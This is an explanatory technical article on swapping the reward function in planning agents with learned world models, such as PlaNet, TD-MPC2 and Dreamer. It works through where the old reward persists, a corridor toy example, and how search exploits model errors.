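# Replacing the reward in planning agents that use learned world models

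## What replacing the reward in a planner means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns rewards, such as a point for reaching a target or a small deduction for each unit of fuel. Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts what follows an action, and choose actions by simulating the possibilities in that model and comparing the results. The planner is the procedure that does the comparing. Engineers have long used planners, under the name model predictive control, to run power grids and chemical plants, usually with hand-written models.

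A world model describes how an environment responds to actions, and that response does not depend on which outcomes are rewarded. It should therefore be possible to replace a trained agent's reward, keep everything else, and get an agent with the same abilities and a different goal. Whether this works bears on a dispute in AI safety over whether a system's abilities are separable from its goals. If the two are in separate parts of an agent, its operator can easily correct a badly chosen goal, but someone with worse intentions can just as easily install a harmful one. If training mixes them, each new goal requires new training, and the old goal may continue to influence the agent after the operator has supposedly removed it.

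According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), people can reuse a world model across tasks by redefining the goal or the reward, without relearning the dynamics from scratch. In their survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Moerland, Broekens and Jonker trace this idea to Atkeson and Santamaria, who in 1997 changed the reward in a pendulum swing-up task after 100 trials and found that an agent with a model adapted much faster and needed less new data. But a pendulum is a small system. Current agents train several networks at once on the same rewards, and the old reward affects more than one of them.

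### How a planner scores a sequence of actions

At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment moves from its current state to a next state, following a rule called the dynamics. The reward function gives each step a number, and the agent's objective is the return, the discounted sum of all future rewards. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), which presents a planning agent for simulated robots, uses the standard form of discounting, which multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third.

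A policy is a rule, in practice a network, that maps a state directly to an action. A value function estimates the return that the agent can still expect from a given state. Changing the reward changes the value function but not the dynamics, so the same action in a given state still leads to the same next state.

Most current agents plan over something more compact than raw images or sensor readings. An encoder compresses each observation into a latent state, an internal code written z. The world model predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action, and a reward head, a small network attached to the model, predicts the reward from the latent state. The planner takes a candidate sequence of H actions, where H is the planning horizon, runs the sequence through the model, and adds up

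$$\text{score} = \hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\hat r_{H-1} + \gamma^{H} V(z_H)$$

The first H terms are predicted rewards. The last is the terminal value, the value function's estimate of the rewards that would follow the state where the simulation stops. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again.

Designers differ on whether to include the last term. The planner in *Learning Latent State Spaces for Planning through Reward Prediction* (2019) leaves it out, so it ignores rewards more than H steps away. TD-MPC2 includes it, as does the planner in *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026), which combines predicted rewards and a learned terminal value with a diffusion model, a type of model used to generate images, for the dynamics. Lowrey and colleagues, in *Plan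 Online, Learn Offline* (2018), put the worst-case error from leaving the term out on the order of the largest single reward divided by 1 − γ, which is a hundred times that reward when γ is 0.99.

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, describe what an ideal agent with a model would do. It would predict observations and rewards accurately for any hypothetical sequence of actions, and it would work out the best action afresh, from its latest model, every time it had to act. Such an agent could take on a new reward at once. Real agents have to act in fractions of a second and cannot search every future to its end, so they store the results of earlier learning in a value function and a policy, and what they store belongs to one reward.

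### Where the old reward persists

There are four places to look: the reward head, the value function together with the policy, the latent state, and the data.

The reward head learns to predict the rewards in its training data, and it keeps predicting them after the task changes. Removing it is easy, because the planner only needs a function that returns a number for each simulated step, but finding a replacement that works on latent codes is harder. A designer can write down "the box stands on the target" but doesn't know which coordinates of the code hold the box's position. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) attribute the usual need to fit a new reward head for every new task to this missing link between task descriptions and latent codes.

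The value function carries the old reward less visibly. In training, its target for a state is the reward the agent has just received plus γ times its own estimate for the next state. Repeated updates therefore spread a reward back to every state from which the agent can reach it, until the value function alone contains enough of the task for a planner to pursue it. In *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, Lowrey and colleagues tested this directly. They trained a value function for a simulated humanoid that had to get up from the floor, then removed all the step-by-step rewards and had the planner search 64 steps ahead using only the value of the final state. The humanoid still made steady progress. If an operator changes only the reward head, the planner still scores the end of every simulated sequence with a value function trained on the old reward.

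The policy learns to choose actions that the value function rates highly, so it inherits the old task indirectly. In TD-MPC2 the policy also supplies a fraction of the planner's candidate sequences, so the old task affects which sequences the planner considers as well as how it scores them. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) measures how far a policy can lag behind a changing reward. Its robot learner infers the reward from demonstrations while it trains, so the reward keeps shifting early on. During that period, the policy fell behind the best plan under the current reward, and it fell further behind when the reward changed faster. In every training run, the planner at first succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than the policy alone, but the policy did better than the planner once the reward had settled.

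An inherited policy can help when the reward changes. Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, removed components of their agents one at a time and found that both the dynamics model and the policy from an earlier phase helped with new rewards. The policy may have helped because that phase rewarded exploration rather than a particular task.

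The latent state is harder to inspect and repair. TD-MPC2 trains its encoder, dynamics, reward head and value function together on a loss for predicting the next latent state, the reward and the value. The loss does not require the agent to reconstruct its observations. Hansen and colleagues chose this because they wanted a model that predicts returns and saw little use in one that predicts every pixel. As a result, a detail that never affected the old reward, such as an object's colour, may be missing from the latent state, and then no new reward head can recover it. Tamassia and colleagues rate the dependence on the training reward as full in TD-MPC2 and in MuZero, a game-playing system with a value-equivalent model (one that has to predict only reward, value and policy). They rate it as partial in the Dreamer agents, which learn a policy inside the world model and also train that model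 to reconstruct observations.

Dynamics models fitted to a single reward have a similar problem. *Decision-focused* fitting adjusts a model so that it produces good plans for one reward, even if its predictions are otherwise inaccurate. In the synthetic tests of *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (2023), such models lost much of their performance under reward preferences other than the training one, and when fuel became more expensive the agent failed even to reach its goal. Models fitted only to the observed transitions tended to transfer better. A variant designed to withstand changes of preference lost almost no performance, so the damage comes from how the model is trained, and designers can avoid some of it.

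Even new networks can be biased toward the old reward, because they train on the replay buffer, the store of the agent's past experience. An agent trained on the old reward has mostly visited states that lead to it. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues let a Dreamer agent collect data only while it learned to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then tested it on running backward and on flipping in both directions. It did about as well as an agent that had explored at random.

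The buffer also stores the old reward numbers, which causes trouble if the reward changes during an agent's working life, because old entries then sit beside new ones. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) reduced the reward at one target and found that the agent's reward head kept overestimating it. When they emptied the buffer as the reward changed, the reward head predicted that target's reward correctly but lost its accuracy everywhere else. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) reports that deleting only the old samples close to the new ones avoids both problems.

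### Four ways to install a new reward

The easiest way to replace the reward is to write the new one into the planner's score and retrain nothing. In *Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2024), the new score is a weighted sum of the original objective and the average of the new reward over the simulated steps. The agent's goal can then change from one action to the next. This works only if the planner can compute the new reward from the simulated states and the component that proposes candidate actions, which learned from data on earlier behaviour, still proposes useful ones. If the new task is very different from anything in the data, the proposals may be poor and the planner has to search more.

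When the world model simulates in latent codes, the operator can relabel the stored experience by computing the new reward at each step, then fit a new reward head to those values. This takes computation but no new interaction with the environment, and the stored records must contain enough information to compute the new reward. A planner with no terminal value needs no other change, but any other agent still has a value function and policy trained on the old reward.

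To replace the old policy and value function as well, Sekar and colleagues train new ones in imagination. The policy trains on trajectories that the world model generates and the new reward head scores, so the agent takes no steps in the real environment. Researchers call the result zero-shot if the agent then performs the new task straight away. The policy can only be as good as the model is in the region where the new task takes place, so it depends on how well the old data cover that region.

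If the model is wrong in that region, the agent has to collect new episodes, add them to the buffer and train on them, which is the most demanding option. Sekar and colleagues allowed between 100 and 150 such episodes after 1,000 episodes of exploration without any reward. Hansen and colleagues allowed 20,000 environment steps per new task, which is 20 episodes on one of their benchmarks and 100 on the other. These amounts are modest in a simulator, but collecting data on a physical robot can be slow, costly and sometimes dangerous.

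The work needed to give an agent a new goal roughly indicates how separable its old goal was from the rest of the agent. If changing only the planner is enough, the old goal was almost entirely in the reward term, whereas an agent that needs thousands of new steps had its old goal spread through its networks or its data.

### A corridor with two goals

A toy problem shows how much a single component left over from the old reward can affect a planner. A corridor has nine cells, numbered 0 to 8 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 4 and must move one cell left or right at every step. The old reward was 1 for entering cell 0, and the new reward is 1 for entering cell 8 and nothing for cell 0. Entering either end cell finishes the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and the world model is perfect, so any mistake comes from what the agent has stored about the reward.

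The old value function assigns 1 to cell 1, because the next step enters the old goal and its reward is not discounted. Cell 2 has the value 0.9, cell 3 has 0.81, and so on down to 0.590 for cell 6. Suppose the operator puts the new reward into the planner, keeps this value function, and sets the horizon to 2. Cell 8 is four steps away, so no simulated step receives a reward, and each plan's score depends only on the terminal value. Two steps left end in cell 2, for a score of 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729. Two steps right end in cell 6, for 0.81 × 0.590 = 0.478. The agent therefore moves toward the old goal, although the new reward function gives no reward for reaching it.

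These are the scores from cell 4 for several combinations of horizon and terminal value, all with the new reward in the planner:

| Horizon H | Terminal value | Best plan ending left of cell 4 | Best plan ending right of cell 4 | First move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | old | 0.729 | 0.478 | left |
| 2 | none | 0 | 0 | no preference |
| 2 | new | 0.478 | 0.729 | right |
| 4 | none | 0 | 0.729 | right |
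| 4 | old | 0.590 | 0.729 | right |

Removing the terminal value at H = 2 stops the agent from favoring the left, but every plan then scores 0, so the agent has no reason to move either way. With the terminal value kept and H = 4, the simulation reaches cell 8 on the fourth step, and the reward there is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. The best plan on the left goes down the corridor and finishes in cell 2, where the old value function is 0.9, so it scores 0.9⁴ × 0.9 = 0.590. The agent therefore turns right.

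The agent with H = 2 never enters cell 0. Once that cell is within two steps, the planner scores entering it at 0, because the new reward there is zero and the episode ends. The highest-scoring plans stop just short of it, so the agent moves back and forth between cell 2 and its neighbours indefinitely. Wan and colleagues found similar behaviour in a small grid world, where two of the three simple model-based agents they tested failed to adapt to a changed reward. Those agents went to neither goal directly and mostly moved back and forth, receiving no reward.

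A horizon of 4 is also a fragile fix. If the agent starts in cell 3, five steps from the new goal, the four-step planner turns left again, because left scores 0.656 and right scores 0.349. Both goals also have the same reward here. If the old goal's reward were 2, every old value would double, the plan on the left would score 1.181 from cell 4, and the planner would need a horizon of 10 to prefer the new goal.

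*Plan Online, Learn Offline* gives a general bound on the loss from this kind of error. If the value function is wrong by at most ε in any state, the planner's return falls short of the best possible by at most 2γ^H ε / (1 − γ^H). The bound applies here because the old value function is a bad estimate of the new one. In the corridor, ε is 0.469 because the old value of cell 1 is 1 and its correct value under the new reward is 0.531. At H = 4 the bound permits a loss of 1.79, which is more than the total reward available, although the planner makes no mistake from cell 4. The bound is useful for showing that the worst-case loss shrinks as the horizon grows, but it is much too loose for an operator to determine which horizon is long enough.

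Longer horizons also make model errors matter more, because learned world models are imperfect. Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound with errors in both the model and the value function. As H increases, the value function's part of the bound shrinks as above, while the part from compounding errors in the model's predictions grows. They also point out that in practice nobody knows the size of either error, so nobody can compute the best horizon. Search also takes more computation. The corridor has 4 possible plans at H = 2 and 1,024 at H = 10 (fewer if one stops counting at the end cells), and a robot arm with continuous joint movements has no finite list of plans to search. Tamassia and colleagues give both reasons, slowness and drifting predictions, for not simply planning deeper in a learned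 model that has no value function. With a new value function the corridor needs a horizon of only 2, but that value function has to be trained first.

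## PlaNet and TD-MPC2: searching over action sequences

PlaNet comes closest to letting an operator simply replace a planning agent's reward, because it has neither a policy nor a value function. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to control simulated robots from camera images. PlaNet learns a world model with a reward head, and before every action it searches for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward. Traces of an old reward can therefore persist only in the reward head, the latent state and the data. TD-MPC2 controls more complicated bodies, up to a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions, but it searches only three steps ahead and uses a value function to estimate all later reward, which makes its reward much harder to replace.

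### PlaNet's world model

A single camera image does not show how fast anything is moving. In one of PlaNet's tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart, the cart can even leave the picture. The latent state therefore has to store what earlier images showed. Hafner and colleagues call their design a recurrent state-space model, and it splits the latent state into two parts:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad s_t \sim p(s_t \mid h_t)$$

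The deterministic part, h, is the memory. A recurrent network f computes it from the previous latent state and the last action a. The stochastic part, s, represents whatever the agent cannot be sure of. The model draws its 30 numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution whose mean and spread depend on h.

The model has three more networks. The encoder uses h and the current image to produce a corrected distribution for s. The decoder reconstructs the image from h and s, and the reward head predicts the reward from them. The planner has no future images, so the model uses its own predictions of s during the search, when the decoder is not run.

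Hafner and colleagues also trained versions of the agent with only one of the two parts. Both parts mattered on all six tasks, and without the stochastic part the agent did not learn at all. The researchers suggest that the tasks look random to an agent that cannot see the full starting state, and that the noise may also add a safety margin to the plans. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this two-part design as a common structure for latent world models.

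The training loss has three terms for each step t:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_t\Big[-\ln p(o_t\mid h_t,s_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid h_t,s_t)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s_t\mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(s_t\mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here o is the image, r is the reward and q is the encoder's distribution. The first two terms penalise errors in the reconstructed image and the predicted reward. Each amounts to a squared error because both predictions are Gaussians with fixed variance. The third term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution, which uses the image, is from the distribution the model predicted without it. Reducing this term trains the model to predict what the next image will reveal, as planning requires.

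Each image has 64 × 64 pixels in three colour channels, or 12,288 numbers, and comes with a single reward, so the images probably shape the latent state far more than the reward does. This makes it easier to replace the reward later, because the latent state can encode objects that help the decoder reconstruct the image even if they were irrelevant to the original task.

### The cross-entropy method

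PlaNet's planner is the cross-entropy method, a general technique for optimising by repeated sampling. Hafner and colleagues chose it partly because it solved all their tasks when they gave it the true simulator in place of a learned model. For each decision it does the following:

1. For each of the next 12 steps, set up a Gaussian over the possible actions, with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Draw 1,000 sequences of 12 actions from these Gaussians.
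3. Run each sequence through the world model once and add up the predicted rewards.
4. Keep the 100 sequences with the highest totals, and reset the mean and spread of every Gaussian to match them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.
6. Execute the mean of the first action, look at the new image, and start again from step 1.

Each decision requires simulating 10,000 sequences, or 120,000 steps in the model, which is feasible because the model predicts compact codes without generating images. The agent repeats each chosen action for two to eight simulator steps, depending on the task, so a 12-step plan covers 24 to 96 steps of a 1,000-step episode. Each sequence's score is the undiscounted sum of its 12 predicted rewards, with no terminal value.

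The refitting in step 4 matters. A version that took the best of 1,000 random sequences, without any refitting, did worse on every task.

After 1,000 episodes, PlaNet scored between 662 and 951 on the six tasks, where the maximum is about 1,000. D4PG, an algorithm that learns a policy from images without planning, scored higher on five of the six, but it had trained for 100,000 episodes. Hafner and colleagues also ran the same search with the true simulator to separate the model's errors from the planner's. When the task was to make a simulated cheetah run, the planner did as well with the learned model as with the simulator (662 against 656). When the task was to spin an object with a robot finger, the planner scored only 825 even with the true simulator, while D4PG scored 985. Part of PlaNet's shortfall on that task therefore comes from the search itself.

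### Exchanging PlaNet's reward

To give PlaNet a new goal, an operator only has to relabel the stored episodes and fit a new reward head. Relabelling may take some work because the episodes contain images, actions and old rewards, but not the positions and speeds that designers usually compute rewards from.

Hafner and colleagues list transfer to other tasks among the advantages of learned dynamics, but they did not replace a trained agent's reward. In one experiment, they froze a trained dynamics model and trained small networks to predict the simulator's true positions, velocities and reward from the latent state. These predictions stayed accurate when they ran the model further ahead than the planner's 12 steps. A new reward that depends on positions and velocities should therefore also be predictable from the latent state, at least in the kinds of states that the agent had visited.

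In the other experiment, they trained a single agent on all six tasks. They padded the action lists to equal length, collected one episode of each task in turn, and did not tell the agent which task it was facing. It learned all six, though more slowly than six separate agents. This is good evidence that one world model can learn several environments, but weak evidence about exchanging rewards. The six tasks involve six different bodies, so the image alone shows which reward applies, and one reward head can learn all six without conflict. If two of the tasks had been walking and running with the same body, the same image would have had two different correct rewards, and the agent would have needed another signal to tell the tasks apart.

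The lack of a value function makes the reward easy to replace, but it also limits what the agent can do with a new one. If the new goal is more than 12 planned steps away and nothing on the way earns a reward, the search has no basis for preferring one action sequence over another, as in the corridor with a horizon of 2 and no terminal value. Extending the horizon does not always help. On the cheetah task with the true simulator, results were poor at a horizon of 6, best near 8, and worse again at much longer horizons as the search space grew.

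The latent state is less of an obstacle than in most agents, but it may lack details that the new reward needs. A small object fills few pixels, so a blurred reconstruction of it adds little to the loss. If the old reward depended on that object, the reward term would push the model to represent it precisely. The reward term would not do this for a different small object that only the new reward depends on.

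The training data are probably the biggest limit on replacing the reward. Hafner and colleagues compared PlaNet with a version trained only on randomly chosen actions. Random data were enough for some tasks, but not for the cart, finger or two-legged walker tasks, where the agent had to collect more data by planning with its partly trained model, then train again. A walker that moves at random stays on the ground, so its data never include an upright body taking steps. An agent trained only to walk has little data on other movements. PlaNet adapted poorly when Wan and colleagues changed the reward partway through training, whether or not they emptied its replay buffer.

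### TD-MPC2's three-step search

In TD-MPC2, Hansen and colleagues made the opposite choice to PlaNet's on nearly every point that matters for replacing the reward. TD-MPC2 has no decoder. Its planner looks 3 steps ahead, compares 512 action sequences per round and usually runs 6 rounds, which is about 9,000 simulated steps per decision against PlaNet's 120,000. This small search is enough because 24 of the 512 sequences come from a learned policy and each decision starts from the previous plan, shifted by one step. When the planner refits its sampling distribution, it gives better-scoring sequences more weight, whereas PlaNet weights its best 100 equally. With one set of hyperparameters, TD-MPC2 outperformed earlier agents across 104 simulated control tasks.

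The joint loss for everything except the policy, with the published weights, is:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{t}0.5^{\,t}\Big[20\,\|\hat z_{t+1}-\mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1})\|^2+0.1\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat r_t,r_t)+0.1\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat q_t,q_t)\Big]$$

The first term compares the predicted next latent state with the code that the encoder gives to the observation that actually followed. Training moves the prediction toward that code and treats the code itself as fixed. The second term compares predicted and observed rewards. CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard loss for classification. It applies because TD-MPC2 sorts rewards and values into 101 bins on a logarithmic scale, so that tasks with large rewards do not dominate. The third term trains the value functions toward the target

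$$q_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q\big(z_{t+1}, \pi(z_{t+1})\big)$$

where π is the policy and Q is a value function that rates an action in a state. TD-MPC2 learns five such functions and takes the lower of two, picked at random, to keep the estimate from drifting upward. The policy has its own loss, which keeps some randomness in its choices.

Despite its weight of 20, the first term doesn't ensure that the latent state captures the dynamics, because an encoder that gave every observation the same code would make the term zero. Only the reward and value terms require the code to differ between states, and only where the difference helps to predict the old task's returns. The code may hold more information in practice, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

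The number of parameters in each component of the default model gives a rough idea of how much of the agent belongs to one reward:

| Component | Parameters | What it learns to predict | Under a new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 168,000 | codes that serve the other components | may lack what the new reward depends on |
| Dynamics | 843,000 | the next code | usable as far as the code is |
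| Reward head | 631,000 | the old reward | replace |
| Value functions | 3,157,000 | future old reward | replace |
| Policy | 583,000 | actions with a high old value | replace |

About 81% of the parameters are in the last three rows. In PlaNet only the reward head would be on that list.

Changing only TD-MPC2's reward head would have little effect, because the old value function would still supply nearly all of a plan's score. On the simulated robots of the DeepMind Control Suite, the benchmark PlaNet's tasks also come from, TD-MPC2 uses a discount factor of 0.99. If a plan earned a reward of 1 at every step forever, its score would be 100, with 2.97 from the three simulated rewards and 97.03 from the terminal value. These shares are only a guide, because the planner chooses by the differences between plans.

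Removing the terminal value does not solve the problem either. TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead, which covers only 6 simulator steps because each action lasts for two. PlaNet's planner did poorly on the cheetah at a horizon four times as long, even with a perfect model. An operator who wants to keep TD-MPC2's short search therefore has to train a new value function and a new policy.

### Eighty tasks in one model

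A designer can avoid much of this retraining if the agent learns many rewards from the start. Hansen and colleagues trained single TD-MPC2 agents on 80 tasks at once, 50 with a robot arm and 30 from the Control Suite. The data were 545 million steps from the buffers of 240 single-task agents. All five components receive a task embedding, a list of 96 numbers that the model learns for each task. The embedding identifies the task, which PlaNet's six-task agent had no input to do, so the model can learn several rewards for the same body.

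The score, which averages success rates and scaled returns on a range from 0 to 100, rose with the size of the model:

| Parameters (millions) | Score on 80 tasks | Training time (GPU days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 49.5 | 4.2 |
| 19 | 57.1 | 5.3 |
| 48 | 68.0 | 12 |
| 317 | 70.6 | 33 |

An operator can change the trained agent's goal by switching the embedding, with no further training, but only to one of the 80 goals whose rewards the agent learned. The embedding also reflects more than the goal. Hansen and colleagues found that tasks with similar bodies and objects had similar embeddings, and that the objective, such as walking or running, affected the embeddings less.

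For goals outside the list, TD-MPC2 trained a 19-million-parameter agent on 70 tasks and then gave it 20,000 steps on each of 10 held-out tasks. On average, this agent did about twice as well as one trained from scratch. The gain varied by task, and the paper could not determine whether this was due to how similar the old and new tasks were or how well the agent had learned the old ones.

Hansen and colleagues made transfer easier by starting each new task from the embedding of a similar old task that they picked by hand, such as walking for the walker's running task and opening a door for unlocking one. They also retrained the whole network with new rewards from the environment. The result therefore shows that something in the old agent was useful for new goals, but not whether that was the dynamics model, the policy or the encoder. Freezing the dynamics and replacing only the other parts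 would have been more informative about separability, but they did not run that experiment.

### How search finds the errors in a model

A planner maximises an estimate of the return, and the estimate contains errors. Evers's master's thesis on this family of agents, *EfficientTDMPC* (2026), describes a distinct failure mode in which the planner exploits errors in the dynamics model, the reward model or the value function. This happens without any intent on the agent's part, because choosing the highest of many noisy estimates favours the ones that are too high.

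Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, each worth 10, and each estimate has an independent random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 13.2 on average, and the agent will receive 10. The error does no harm here because every plan is equally good. Now suppose that 500 plans lead to familiar states, are worth 11 and have errors with standard deviation 0.1, while the other 500 lead to unfamiliar states, are worth 10 and have errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 11.3 among the familiar plans and 13.0 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will usually pick an unfamiliar plan and receive 10 instead of 11, although its estimates are right on average. Searching more plans makes this worse. In a real network, similar plans have similar errors, so the effect is smaller but in the same direction.

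Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much model accuracy determines whether search helps. They compared TD-MPC2 with MR.Q, which learns a similar world model but uses it only to form good latent states and acts directly from its policy. Because the two agents are so similar, the researchers could add TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and remove it from TD-MPC2.

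Search mostly helped TD-MPC2 and mostly harmed MR.Q, although their models were about equally accurate. In a task where a simulated humanoid must stand, MR.Q's estimates of a plan's return were off by 4 points on average and TD-MPC2's by 41. Yet search lowered MR.Q's return by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234. Search also lowered TD-MPC2's return on four of five tasks from Gym, an older benchmark.

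Chang and colleagues trace the harm to the value function. The planner collects the data, but the value target above estimates the next state's value assuming the policy acts there. The policy's action is often one the planner did not take, so the data contain no outcome to correct the estimate, and overestimates persist. The next search then favors the overestimated actions. Chang and colleagues found that, by the end of training, adding search to MR.Q had produced overestimates in nearly every environment. Computing the targets with the planner would remove the mismatch, but it would require a full search for each of the 256 samples in every training batch.

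Their remedy is to train ten value functions and use the lowest estimate, both in the targets and at the end of each simulated plan. They add this change to MR.Q with search and call the result MRS.Q. The comparison below covers more than 50 tasks, with a million training steps on each. It includes three successors of TD-MPC2 from 2025, TD-M(PC)², BMPC and BOOM, which train the policy to stay close to the planner's choices. Gym scores are relative to those of an older algorithm, TD3, and the other scores are returns divided by 1,000.

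| Agent | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench without hands | HumanoidBench with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| BOOM | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

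The lowest-of-ten rule matters on Gym and on the humanoid with hands, where cutting the number of value functions to two lowered MRS.Q's score by 0.63 and 0.40 respectively. The rule made little difference on the Control Suite, where MR.Q without search still did slightly better than MRS.Q. Chang and colleagues suggest that overestimation is less severe there because rewards come at every step and episodes never end early.

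They also show that search can fail even when the estimates are correct. Suppose that in each state of a chain, one of ten actions moves the agent forward and the other nine make success impossible. With a perfect model and a perfect value function, 1,000 random plans of 3 steps include a successful one 63% of the time. At 10 steps, the probability is about one in ten million. This is a serious problem for an operator who wants to plan further ahead instead of using a value function, as PlaNet does. PlaNet's refitting does not help if all 1,000 sequences in the first round score zero.

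### Why a new reward may make the errors worse

None of these experiments changed the reward, but the mechanism suggests that changing it would make the problem worse. While an agent trains on one reward, it tends to correct its mistakes. When the planner overrates a plan, the agent carries it out, gets less reward than predicted, and adds the outcome to the buffer. PlaNet collects a new episode after every 100 training updates for this reason. Over time, the model becomes accurate in the states that the planner favored under the old reward, including those it had overrated.

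A new reward gives high value to states that the old planner did not seek out, so the agent has never tested its predictions there. The new reward head also has to extrapolate in these states, because it trains on relabelled old data with few examples of high new reward. In the example with two groups of plans, the new reward moves the valuable plans from the familiar group to the unfamiliar one, and the search selects the most overrated among them. In a zero-shot test, nothing corrects these errors before they affect the agent's actions.

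This would affect PlaNet only through its dynamics model and reward head, over the 12 steps it plans ahead. TD-MPC2 also needs a new value function. If that function is trained only on old data, its targets depend on actions that the data do not contain, which Chang and colleagues blame for overestimation.

The usual defence is to penalise uncertain plans, and an operator can do some of this without retraining. Hansen and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each plan's estimated return in proportion to how much the value functions disagreed about it. For the 19-million-parameter agent on 80 tasks, a small penalty raised the score from 56.5 to 62.0, but one ten times larger lowered it to 44.1. This penalty is of limited use after the reward is replaced, because the old value functions disagree about returns under the old reward. Evers also trains several dynamics models and averages the return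 estimates over them, which reduced the planner's exploitation of any single model. Disagreement between dynamics models about the next state does not depend on a particular reward, so it should remain informative when the reward changes.

But penalising unfamiliar states also hinders a new goal, because the familiar states are the ones the old reward led the agent to visit. A strong penalty could keep the agent close to its old behaviour even after the operator has replaced every component that held the old reward, while a weak one leaves the agent exposed to the model's errors.

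## Dreamer: a policy trained inside the model

Dreamer keeps PlaNet's kind of world model, with its recurrent memory and image decoder, but does not search when it acts. In *Dream to Control* (2019), Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues trained a policy on trajectories simulated by the world model, and the finished agent runs that policy. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as moving the computation for planning into training.

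Training a policy inside the model cut training time from 11 hours per million environment steps with PlaNet to about 3 with Dreamer. It also raised the average score over 20 simulated control tasks, from PlaNet's 332 points to 823 for Dreamer after five million steps. But it built the old reward into the policy, which chooses every action.

### The training loop

Dreamer alternates between learning and acting. In the 2019 version, one round of learning goes as follows:

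1. Draw 50 recorded sequences of 50 steps each from the replay buffer, and train the world model on them, including its reward head.
2. Encode every recorded step into a latent state, which gives 2,500 starting points.
3. From each starting point, let the policy choose an action and the model predict the next latent state, and repeat this for 15 steps.
4. Predict the reward in each simulated state with the reward head, and the rewards that would follow it with the value function.
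5. Combine these predictions into a return for each simulated state.
6. Adjust the policy to get higher returns, and adjust the value function to predict the returns more accurately.

After 100 rounds, the agent runs its policy for one episode in the real environment, with random noise added to the actions, and stores the result. The policy therefore learns from 3.75 million simulated steps for every 1,000-step episode.

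Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced the third version of the agent, DreamerV3, which uses one set of hyperparameters for more than 150 tasks. They define the return in step 5 as a recursion that starts at the last simulated step, T, and works backward:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, c_t\big[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda\, R_{t+1}\big],\qquad R_T = v_T$$

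Here r is the predicted reward, v is the value function's estimate, and c is 1 if the model predicts that the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The constant λ, set to 0.95, controls how much the return relies on the simulation. If λ were 1, the return would be the simulated rewards plus one terminal value, which is how a planner scores a sequence of actions. If λ were 0, it would be a single reward plus the value of the next state. (The 2023 paper and its *Nature* version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), print the value with index t, but the definition in *Dream to Control* uses the next state's value, as here.)

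The versions differ in how they adjust the policy. The 2019 agent calculates how a small change in each action would change the return, by working backward through the world model's equations. DreamerV3 makes an action more likely if its return was higher than the value function expected, and less likely if it was lower. It also scales down large returns and gives the policy a small bonus for staying random, so the same settings work for rewards of very different sizes. An operator can therefore install a new reward with a different scale without retuning the settings.

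The value function lets Dreamer pursue distant rewards with a short simulation. Hafner and colleagues compared the 2019 agent with PlaNet's search and with a version of Dreamer that had a policy but no value function. With 20 simulated steps, Dreamer did better than both on 16 of the 20 tasks and tied on the other four. But the value function also ties Dreamer more closely to a single reward.

### What a new reward head does on its own

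When Dreamer acts, it encodes the latest image and its memory into a latent state, and the policy turns that state into an action. This calculation doesn't use the reward head, so replacing only the reward head of a trained Dreamer leaves its behaviour unchanged. The same replacement would make PlaNet start pursuing the new reward at its next decision and would change TD-MPC2's behaviour slightly.

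To change Dreamer's behaviour, the operator also has to repeat steps 2 to 6 until the policy and value function have adapted, which requires computation but no environment steps. A simulated robot needs little computation. Hafner and colleagues list 0.1 GPU days for an entire DreamerV3 run of a million environment steps, including world-model training. A run in the video game Minecraft took 8.9 GPU days.

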